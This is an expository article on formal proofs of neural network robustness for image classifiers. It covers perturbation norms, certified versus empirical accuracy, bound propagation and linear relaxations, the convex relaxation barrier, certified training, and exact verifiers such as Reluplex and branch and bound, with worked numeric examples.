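# Formal proofs of neural network robustness and whether they can give threat-independent metrics

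## What a robustness proof states

A formal proof of robustness guarantees that, for one given input, no alteration within stated limits will change the category that a classifier assigns. The classifier is most often a neural network that sorts images. Researchers want such proofs because networks that do well on ordinary data can fail when someone deliberately makes small changes to the data, which can be too faint for a person to see. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of these failures to two groups working independently in about 2013, one around Battista Biggio and one around Christian Szegedy. Szegedy's group named the altered inputs adversarial examples, the term still used today.

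### Classifiers, norms and perturbation sets

A classifier takes a list of numbers x, computes a score fᵢ(x) for each class i, and outputs the class with the highest score, written F(x) = argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x). For an image, the numbers are pixel brightnesses, usually scaled from 0 to 1.

A classifier gives a two-pixel image x = (x₁, x₂) the scores f_cat = 2x₁ and f_dog = x₂ + 0.3, and answers with the higher-scoring label. For the image x = (0.5, 0.4), the scores are 1.0 and 0.7, so the answer is "cat". Darkening the first pixel to 0.38 and brightening the second to 0.48 produces an adversarial example, because the scores become 0.76 and 0.78 and the answer changes to "dog".

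The size of that change is usually measured with an lp norm. The l-infinity norm takes the largest change to any pixel, here 0.12. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(0.12² + 0.08²), or about 0.144. The l1 norm adds up all the changes and gives 0.20. The choice of norm hardly matters with two pixels, but it does with many. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. A faint haze that shifts every pixel by 0.1 has size 0.1 in l-infinity, 2.8 in l2 and 78.4 in l1. Turning a single black pixel white has size 1 in all three, so it is ten times larger than the haze in l-infinity but about 78 times smaller in l1.

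A norm and a limit, written ε, define a perturbation set, which contains the altered versions of an input that an attacker is assumed to be able to produce. With l-infinity and ε = 0.1, the set around the two-pixel image is a square in which the first pixel runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.3 to 0.5. With l2 the set is a disc, and with l1 it is a diamond. The set need not come from a norm. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write it as G(x), the region of all allowed alterations of x, and keep only the part that contains valid images.

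A threat model covers the attacker's goals and knowledge as well as the perturbation set, but a proof needs only the set. The usual assumption about knowledge is the most pessimistic one. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, assumes an attacker who has the network's full architecture and all its parameters, so a guarantee under this assumption does not depend on keeping the network secret.

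### Local robustness

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, give the standard definition. A classifier F is ε-locally robust at x if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε: F(x′) = F(x).

A robustness proof states that the classifier gives the same answer for x and for every input within distance epsilon of x, measured in the chosen norm.

A robustness proof must cover every allowed change to an input, and there are too many to test one by one. A picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, each stored as one of 256 levels. A common benchmark lets each number move by up to two levels, written ε = 2/255. Each number can then take up to five values, so the count of possible images has more than two thousand digits.

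A proof replaces the enumeration with a calculation about the margin between the score of the right class and the score of a rival. Li and colleagues describe the task as finding the smallest value of this margin in the perturbation set. If that value is above zero for every rival class, no perturbation in the set can change the answer. In the two-pixel case, the worst an l-infinity attacker can do is darken the first pixel by ε and brighten the second by ε, which leaves a margin of 2(0.5 − ε) − (0.4 + ε + 0.3) = 0.3 − 3ε. This is positive for every ε below 0.1, so the calculation covers infinitely many images without running any attack.

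It works because the scores are linear in the input. A deep network introduces nonlinearity at every layer, and most proof methods are different ways of handling it.

The definition concerns a single input, and guarantees over all inputs need more than this. It also doesn't require the model's answer to be correct. As Brau and colleagues point out, if a model is confidently wrong at x, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Some definitions do require correctness. The one in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) requires the answer on every x′ to equal the true label, so an input that the network misclassifies can never pass.

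### The smallest change that alters the answer

Robustness can also be measured as a distance, rather than as a yes or no at a fixed ε. The minimum adversarial distortion is the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer on an input. For the two-pixel image it is 0.1 in l-infinity, about 0.134 in l2 and 0.15 in l1. Changes of exactly these sizes can at most produce a tie, but slightly larger ones can alter the answer. The l1 figure comes from putting the whole change into the first pixel, which counts double in the cat score. Each number limits the other two, through the rules for converting between norms, but they are different facts about the same classifier and image.

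Researchers can't read the minimum distance to an adversarial example directly off a real network, so they bound it from above and below. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write this as β_L ≤ Δ_min ≤ β_U, where Δ_min is the minimum distance. Any successful attack gives an upper bound, so if an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.16, the minimum is at most 0.16. A proof gives a lower bound, called the certified radius. If the proof shows that no point within 0.075 changes the network's answer, the certified radius is 0.075 and the minimum is at least that large.

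Both numbers could easily arise in the two-pixel case. An attack that only darkens the first pixel, in steps of 0.04, first succeeds at 0.16. A proof that the margin shrinks at most four times as fast as ε grows (the true factor is three) certifies 0.3/4 = 0.075. Better attacks reduce the upper number and better proofs raise the lower one, but neither can cross the true value of 0.1.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, closed the gap on a small scale. They used Reluplex, a program that takes a distance and either proves that no adversarial example exists within it or returns one. They searched between zero and the distance that a strong attack had reached, using each result to narrow the interval until it was less than 0.001 wide. Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons. For each of ten images, they searched for the minimum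 distance to each of the nine wrong digits, which made 90 searches per norm. In l-infinity, 38 of the 90 finished. On those, the attack's average distance was 0.042, and the average proven minimum was 0.038. The averages are close, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the best distance the iterative attack had found, because the attack had settled into a local minimum.

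They then repeated the exercise on a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples and trains the network on them. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, the average minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No later attack can change that result for those 35 cases, but they may not be typical. Over all 90 searches on the ordinary network, the attack's average distance was 0.063, so the searches that finished tended to be those with a nearby adversarial example.

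### Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

For a whole test set, evaluators usually fix ε and count. The quantity they want is the true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and on which it is locally robust. Running an attack on every input gives one estimate, the share that is still correct afterwards. Running a proof procedure gives another: certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at the stated radius. The three always stand in the same order:

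certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Accuracy under attack is too high whenever the attack misses adversarial examples, and attacks do miss them because they are heuristic searches. Most follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels most increase the network's error. A defence can make the gradient misleading without removing the adversarial examples. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a defence that compressed each image before classifying it. An attack that computed gradients through the compressor left accuracy at about 79%, the same as with no attack. When the attack used gradients from a substitute network, the same classifier's accuracy fell to about 1%. Smaller overestimates are common. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes a defence whose accuracy kept falling as the attack took more steps, reaching 76.10%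 at 100 steps, and notes that stronger attacks may lower it further. As Mangal and colleagues put it, such a figure depends on when one measures it and with which attacks.

Certified accuracy cannot fall in this way, because a certificate already covers every point in the perturbation set, including any that a future attack might try. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, observe that one counterexample inside a certified radius refutes the certificate, whereas one adversarial example does not refute a reported robust accuracy, since that figure allows for failures. A counterexample to a certificate would mean a mistake in the proof or the code, not progress in attacks.

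What certified accuracy can do is rise without any change to the network, and the reason lies in the programs that produce the certificates.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, an input and a perturbation set and tries to establish local robustness. It is sound if it never certifies a property that is false. Everything said so far about proofs assumes soundness, though some methods guarantee it only with high probability, such as 99.9%. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returned "unknown" on every input would be sound. The running time of a complete verifier, however, can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues remark that under a time limit, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete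 one and leaves some cases open.

The scoring of the field's annual competition reflects these priorities. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that each consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong result lost 150 points. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation has to supply the evidence. This is reasonable, since anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

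An incomplete verifier may fail to certify a robust input but never certifies a non-robust one, so certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) gives an MNIST example in which attacks had shown that at most 48% of inputs could be robust. A slow, precise verifier certified 22%, partly because it failed to converge on some inputs. Running a faster, less precise verifier first, and then the slow one on the inputs still uncertified, certified 36%.

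The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be far wider. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design at ε = 2/255 in l-infinity. The first used plain adversarial training and kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the 500 images tried. The second, whose training also rewarded provability, kept 70.71% accuracy under attack, and the verifier certified 64.4% of the same images. The first network's true robust accuracy could therefore lie almost anywhere between 1% and 73%, so its low certified figure is not evidence that it is fragile. For the second network, the range is only about six points wide.

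When a complete verifier finishes on every input, the upper and lower bounds are equal. Tjeng and colleagues achieved this for four MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained to resist l-infinity changes of a different size. The table gives error rates, so here the attack provides the lower bound.

| ε | Error with no attack | Error found by attack | Exact error | Error that an earlier, incomplete proof could not rule out |
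|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At radius 0.1 the attack underestimated the error by about a quarter of a percentage point, and at 0.4 by almost ten points. The earlier proof's bound was further from the true error than the attack's estimate at every radius. The attack was therefore more accurate for these networks, but the proof was safer because its bound could not understate the error.

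### Independent of what?

Weng and colleagues called their score, CLEVER, an "attack-independent robustness metric", and the phrase has spread. CLEVER is an estimate rather than a proof, but the phrase describes proofs exactly. A certificate by definition covers every point in the perturbation set, so it holds against any attack that stays inside the set, however the attack finds its points.

A threat-independent metric would hold, or would rank classifiers the same way, whatever the perturbation set. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) presents the average distance from the data to the decision boundary (the surface where the answer changes) as an alternative to worst-case accuracy at a fixed ε. It calls robustness measured this way "purely a property of the classifier", independent of the adversary's strength. This measure removes ε but still depends on the norm. For example, the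 two-pixel image lies 0.1, 0.134 or 0.15 from its boundary, depending on the norm used. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) distinguishes the choice of distance function from the choice of scale for what counts as small, and finds that a comparison made at one ε may not hold at a slightly larger or smaller one. It proposes a curve of error against ε instead, which still requires a distance function.

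Researchers disagree about whether anything can remove the perturbation set altogether and whether the usual sets are the right ones. Mangal and colleagues report the criticism that norm limits are both too weak, because real attackers need not respect them, and too strong, because they assume an attacker with complete control over the input. A slightly rotated photograph, for instance, shows the same object, but no lp ball represents the set of rotations. Mangal and colleagues still defend norm-bounded robustness as a minimum requirement and as groundwork for other kinds of robustness, and argue that nobody can specify "looks the same to a person" formally enough to prove anything about it.

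## Proofs that bound what each layer can output

The two-pixel classifier has a single linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants. A deep network has many such layers, with an activation function between consecutive layers. The most common activation function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The fastest proof methods start with the perturbation set, compute limits on what the first layer can output, use those limits to bound the second layer's outputs, and continue until they reach the scores.

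The following network is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The network has one input x and classifies it as "class A" when f(x) is positive. The perturbation set contains every x from −1 to 1. On this set, f equals 0.1 up to x = 0, rises to 0.6 at x = 0.5 and stays there. The true minimum is 0.1, so every input in the set is classified as class A, but several standard methods fail to prove this.

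### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. Kaulen and colleagues describe each interval by its centre c and half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and constants b moves the centre to Wc + b and changes the half-width to |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the method applies it to the ends of the interval, c − r and c + r, to get the new ends. IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

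For a single linear layer the result is exact. The two-pixel margin, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3, gets centre 0.3 and half-width 2ε + ε, which reproduces the earlier answer of 0.3 − 3ε. The one-input network goes less well:

1. The input x lies in [−1, 1], so x − 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5].
2. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5].
3. The lowest possible output is 0.1 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the highest is 0.1 + 1 − 0 = 1.1.

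The lower bound is sound, since f never falls below −0.4, but it is negative and so proves nothing about class A. The network could output −0.4 only if ReLU(x) = 0, which requires x ≤ 0, and ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0.5, which requires x = 1. Intervals record the range of each neuron but not which values occur together. In a deep network, every layer introduces this kind of error and carries forward the looseness of earlier bounds.

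### Replacing each ReLU with straight lines

Linear relaxation reduces the error by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the input. Suppose that the number z entering a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is positive the ReLU outputs z, and if u is negative it outputs zero. In both cases it behaves as a linear function, so the calculation stays exact. The difficulty comes from undecided neurons, where l is negative and u is positive, because the graph of the ReLU then has a bend inside the range. The smallest convex region that contains the bent graph is a triangle, and the output y satisfies three constraints:

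y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With a triangle in place of each undecided ReLU, finding the lowest score margin becomes a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. In the example both ReLUs are undecided. The second has l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so its output is at most 0.25(x + 1). The first is at least 0 and at least x. Together these give

f(x) ≥ 0.1 + max(0, x) − 0.25(x + 1),

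and the right-hand side is lowest at x = 0, where it equals −0.15. This is closer to the truth than −0.4, but still not a proof.

Solving linear programs is slow when a network has millions of neurons and each needs its own bounds. Fast-Lin and CROWN, published in 2018 by overlapping teams including Tsui-Wei Weng and Huan Zhang, avoid this by keeping only two lines per undecided neuron. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line is y = αz, where the slope α can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

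*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes how such methods work back from the output to the input. The output is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. To get a lower bound, the method replaces each neuron with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative. This leaves a linear function of the layer before. Repeating the substitution produces a single linear function of the input that lies below the network's output everywhere in the perturbation set. Its minimum over an l-infinity ball is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Drawing the lines requires the bounds l and u for every neuron, so the method must first run the same procedure for each earlier layer, which makes its running time grow with the square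 of the number of layers.

In the example, ReLU(x) has weight +1 and becomes αx, while ReLU(x − 0.5) has weight −1 and becomes 0.25(x + 1). The result is f(x) ≥ −0.15 + (α − 0.25)x, whose minimum on the set is −0.15 − |α − 0.25|, so the quality of the proof depends on α. Fast-Lin makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, which here means α = 0.5. CROWN uses the slope that leaves the least area between the line and the ReLU, which is 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 if it is smaller. Here the two are equal, so the rule doesn't determine the slope, although α = 0 gives a lower bound of −0.4 and α = 1 gives only −0.9.

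| Method | Proven lower bound on f |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.40 |
| Lines with α = 0.5 (Fast-Lin) | −0.40 |
| Lines with α = 0 | −0.40 |
| Lines with α = 1 | −0.90 |
| Lines with α = 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Triangles, solved exactly | −0.15 |
| True minimum | 0.10 |

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a program can adjust the slopes by gradient ascent to improve the bound, and it can stop at any step. This technique is called α-CROWN. Starting from a slope of 0.5, it would move towards 0.25 and recover the linear program's answer without solving a linear program. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines α-CROWN with splitting into cases, came first in both tracks of the 2026 competition.

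Salman and colleagues require only that the perturbation set be convex, so the same approach covers l2 and l1 balls as well as l-infinity. But the set determines every neuron's range and therefore the lines, so each certificate is valid only for the set the verifier started from.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes can raise the bound to the linear program's value but never beyond it. Salman and colleagues measured how much verifiers would gain by reaching that value. The tightest version requires solving two linear programs for every neuron, one for each end of its range, and then one for every rival class. Across their networks, they solved around 100 million linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time.

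They compared the results with a fast approximation by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, a standard gradient attack, and the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues under a one-hour limit. In one set of experiments, they counted errors on the MNIST test images, where an error is an image that the network misclassifies or that some allowed change can make it misclassify. The table gives three of the results, all for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

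| Training | ε | Errors found by attack | True error, from exact verifier | Errors not ruled out by best relaxation | Errors not ruled out by fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified, using the fast method | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

Solving the relaxation exactly removed about ten points of error in the first two rows but left most of the gap. A weak attack can't explain all of the remaining gap, because the exact verifier proved that the adversarially trained network's true error is at most 34.37%. At least 27 points of the 61.59% therefore come from the relaxation.

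Another set of experiments bounded the minimum adversarial distortion in l-infinity, using ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For a small convolutional network with ordinary training on MNIST, the fast method certified an average radius of 0.0150, the best relaxation certified 0.0189, and the attack first succeeded at 0.0527. Across the MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances the attack found. On CIFAR-10 they were about 1.5 to 2 times smaller. The samples were small, but the gap appeared across many architectures, including networks with random weights.

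A better solver can't close this gap, because the constraints themselves are loose. In the one-input network, the combination x = 0, ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0.25 satisfies every triangle constraint and gives an output of −0.15, though the real network never produces that combination. Salman and colleagues also proved that the dual problem, a standard reformulation that several verifiers solve instead, has the same optimum, even when it is the dual of the original network, without the triangles. They call this shared limit the convex relaxation barrier.

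They point to two main ways around it: a verifier can split undecided neurons into cases, as the exact verifiers in the next section do, or relax several neurons together.

### What relaxations can and cannot express

In the one-input example, relaxing the neurons together proves that f(x) ≥ 0.1. The bound follows from adding one constraint, that ReLU(x − 0.5) is never larger than ReLU(x). Separate triangles can't include this constraint because each triangle involves only one neuron.

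Whether a relaxation can give exact bounds depends on the function the network computes. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examines, for each relaxation, which functions have at least one network whose bounds are exact. Triangles and CROWN's pairs of lines allow such a network for every convex piecewise-linear function of one input, but intervals do not. Multi-neuron relaxations allow one for every piecewise-linear function of one input, convex or not, with a single layer.

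Relaxations that treat each neuron separately cannot give exact bounds even for the maximum of two numbers. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, work through the case where both numbers lie between 0 and 1. A network can compute the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation limits the ReLU to at most 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5, so when both inputs are 1 the bound on the sum is 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. No other ReLU network for this function gets exact bounds under the triangle relaxation either. A joint relaxation that also takes x₂ into account adds the constraint that the ReLU is at most 1 − x₂, which lowers the bound to exactly 1.

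Mao and colleagues proved that a convex relaxation can be inexact even when it covers all the neurons in a layer at once. In their example, the first layer and its ReLUs turn a square of inputs into a triangle with two thin spikes along the axes. The corners of the triangle are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the spikes reach out to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 everywhere on that shape. But a convex relaxation has to fill in the space between the spikes, which includes the point (1, 1), where the expression equals 0. Even the best possible relaxation of each whole layer therefore gives a lower bound no higher than 0.

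Scaling the weights can make the error arbitrarily large. The problem remains when several layers are relaxed together, unless the relaxation covers the entire network. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, adding enough layers that merely copy their input puts the two interacting parts of the network too far apart for a joint constraint. The result also holds for common activation functions other than the ReLU. All of the proofs are formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

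These theorems prove that some networks are hard, but useful networks may not be among them. Mao and colleagues also proved that for every ReLU network, there is another that computes the same function on the perturbation set and for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. Their construction needs the exact bounds in advance, so it can't be used for verification, but it shows that the looseness depends on the weights as well as on the function.

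The one-input example shows the same thing with plain intervals. The function f can also be written as

g(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x)).

The inner ReLU's output lies in [0, 1], so 0.5 minus that output lies in [−0.5, 0.5], the outer ReLU's output lies in [0, 0.5], and g lies in [0.1, 0.6]. These bounds are exact. Although f and g give the same output for every x, the method that needs the least computation proves class A for g, while the triangle relaxation fails to do so for f. Someone training a network can therefore try to steer it towards weights like those of g.

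### Putting the bound into the training loss

Certified training does this by including the proven bound in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For two classes with score margin m, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is small when the margin is large and positive. Ordinary training uses the margin on the unaltered input. Adversarial training uses the margin at the worst point an attack finds, and because the attack may miss the true worst point, the resulting loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training uses the proven lower bound on the margin, which makes its loss an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

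If we treat the one-input network's output as the margin, the true worst case of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.644. The interval bound of −0.4 for f gives a loss of 0.913, while the exact bound for g gives 0.644. Certified training therefore favors g, but adversarial training does not, because f and g compute the same function and any attack finds the same margins on both. This helps explain how De Palma's two CIFAR-10 networks could have similar accuracy under attack but very different certified accuracy.

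Sven Gowal and colleagues introduced training with interval bounds in 2018. The bounds are too loose to learn from at first, so their method starts with a tiny perturbation set and widens it over hundreds of passes through the data, while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the certified one. CROWN-IBP, from 2020, uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN's linear bounds for the output, and gradually switches to intervals alone during training.

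Training with intervals consistently produces better networks than training with tighter relaxations, even though intervals are the loosest bounds available. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give two explanations from earlier work. Tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise, and training with intervals produces networks on which intervals are fairly tight, an effect that researchers haven't found with other relaxations. Salman and colleagues had allowed for this possibility in 2019. Their barrier limits what a verifier can prove about a given network, but training can produce networks for which the limit matters less, such as the one in the bottom row of the error table.

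Training on interval bounds alone costs a lot of ordinary accuracy, because it forces the network to be simpler than robustness requires. The leading methods therefore mix certified and adversarial training. SABR runs an attack to find a damaging point in the perturbation set, then propagates intervals from a small box around that point instead of from the whole set. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

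w × (interval loss) + (1 − w) × (adversarial loss).

For f with w = 0.5, this is about 0.78. With either method, the loss is no longer a guaranteed upper limit on the worst case. This does not affect the certificates, because a separate, sound verifier issues them after training.

Melis and colleagues replace the adversarial part with distillation, in which one network is trained to imitate another. The student network is trained on attacked images to match the predictions that an adversarially trained teacher makes on the clean originals, while the interval loss keeps the student's robustness provable. They report state-of-the-art certified accuracy on several benchmarks. In a like-for-like comparison, matching the teacher's outputs gave up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than matching its internal features.

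### How much accuracy the networks keep

Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP for the 2026 competition. The table shows the network with the highest certified accuracy in each setting. All radii are measured in the l-infinity norm. TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
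|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified figure is not far below the 73.26% that De Palma's adversarially trained network kept under AutoAttack. The difference is much larger at 8/255, where Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% under AutoAttack in 2024, roughly twice the certified 35.49%. The need for a proof does not explain the whole difference, because their networks were much larger and were trained on many additional generated images. Their figure is also only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, while 35.49% is a lower limit for a different network.

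Better verifiers would not help much at 8/255. The verifier ran out of time on only 1.34% of the test images, so the true robust accuracy of that network is at most 36.83%. The low accuracy comes from the network that certified training produced, which misclassifies 43% of even unaltered images.

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled. They searched 300 configurations of each method and compared the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. At 2/255, these all came from SABR and MTL-IBP. At 8/255, some still came from plain interval training and CROWN-IBP, and the differences between methods were modest. Part of the apparent progress since 2018 had come from poor tuning of the older methods. They also found that tuning on the test images, a common practice in the field, inflates results. Every method did worse when they tuned on held-out training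 images instead. Published certified accuracies remain valid for the images tested, but they may overstate how often the same network would be certified on new ones.

Nearly all of this work concerns l-infinity. Melis and colleagues describe this restriction as standard in certified training, and Kaulen and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to other threat models. Intervals suit l-infinity because an l-infinity ball is a box. The smallest box around an l2 ball of CIFAR-10 images has corners about 55 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so a method that started with that box would have to prove robustness over a much larger region than the l2 certificate requires.

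## Exact verification by splitting into cases

The triangle relaxation failed on the one-input network, f(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), because both ReLUs were undecided. Fixing every ReLU as either active (passing its input on) or inactive (outputting zero) makes the network a linear function, and the inputs that produce those states form a region with flat sides. A linear program can find the exact lowest margin in that region, so a verifier that checks every combination of states covers the perturbation set without approximation.

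The example has two ReLUs and so four combinations:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | Inputs | f(x) | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | −1 to 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 + x | 0.1 |
| Active | Active | 0.5 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Inactive | Active | None | – | – |

The lowest value is 0.1, so the network assigns class A to every input in the set. But each extra ReLU doubles the number of combinations, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. A usable verifier therefore has to settle most cases without checking them individually.

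In the example, one split is enough. The second ReLU changes state at x = 0.5, which cuts the set into two parts:

1. For x from −1 to 0.5, the second ReLU outputs zero, so f(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x). A ReLU is never negative, so f(x) is at least 0.1.
2. For x from 0.5 to 1, both ReLUs are active, so f(x) = 0.1 + x − (x − 0.5) = 0.6.

The verifier never had to split the first ReLU. After this cut, even plain intervals prove class A, with a lower bound of 0.1 on each part. If the verifier instead cuts at x = 0, where the first ReLU changes state, intervals still give a lower bound of −0.4 for the part from 0 to 1, so the verifier has to split again. The order in which a verifier splits neurons can therefore determine how much work a proof takes.

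### Reluplex

Reluplex, the program Carlini and colleagues used to compute exact minimum distances, delays splitting for as long as it can. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017, *Reluplex*) built it on the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repeatedly corrects values that fall outside their limits. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, lets the pair temporarily violate the ReLU function, and then repairs it by changing one of the two values. It splits a neuron into an active and an inactive case only after repairing the same pair five times.

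Their worked example uses a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and asks whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1:

1. Every variable starts at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two ReLUs, so the first ReLU's output has to rise to 0.5 as well.
3. The first ReLU's input is still 0, which doesn't match, so Reluplex raises that too.
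4. This input is x itself, so x becomes 0.5. The second ReLU's input becomes −0.5 and its output is already 0, as it should be.

The search ends at x = 0.5 without any splits. Reluplex proves a property by searching in the same way for an input that violates it, and the proof is complete when every branch of the search has ended in a contradiction. Each split also narrows the possible ranges of other neurons. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the rest.

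They tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and 300 ReLUs. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes and could replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Given eight simple queries and a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered every query in at most 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three, and it appears from its logs to have timed out whenever a query needed splitting. Of four general-purpose logic solvers, two answered two queries each and the others answered none.

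Harder properties took far longer. One of them concerns a distant and much slower intruder, and requires the network's score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold (the network recommends the action with the lowest score). Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on four others. The 41 proofs took 1.5 million splits, or around 37,000 per network, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible cases. By 2026 this benchmark was easy. Ladner and colleagues report that three verifiers settled all 186 of its instances with a time limit of about two minutes per instance.

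### A switch for every neuron

Mixed-integer programming hands the splitting to a general-purpose optimiser. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Tjeng and colleagues, whose exact error rates appeared earlier, used this approach. For an undecided ReLU with input z between l and u and output y, the encoding adds a switch a that must be 0 or 1:

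y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

When a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z, and when a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, so the encoding is exact. Neurons whose state is already known need no switch. Bounds that are quick to compute are therefore useful here too, since tighter values of l and u leave fewer neurons undecided.

If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the four constraints describe exactly the triangle from the previous section. The false solution that made the triangle proof fail, with x = 0 and ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0.25, requires a = 0.5. The mixed-integer encoding excludes it because a must be 0 or 1.

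When Li and colleagues surveyed the field, mixed-integer verifiers, which use general-purpose optimisers, could handle medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks if they had been trained to make robustness easier to prove. Networks with ordinary or adversarial training were still hard to verify this way, even on MNIST.

### Branch and bound

The strongest current verifiers split neurons themselves and use the fast bounds of the previous section on each piece. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out the basic procedure, called branch and bound:

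1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise choose an undecided ReLU and create two subproblems, one in which it is active and one in which it is inactive.
3. Compute a bound for each subproblem. Drop those with a positive bound and split the others again.
4. Stop when no subproblems remain. Every input belongs to one of the dropped cases, so the property holds everywhere.

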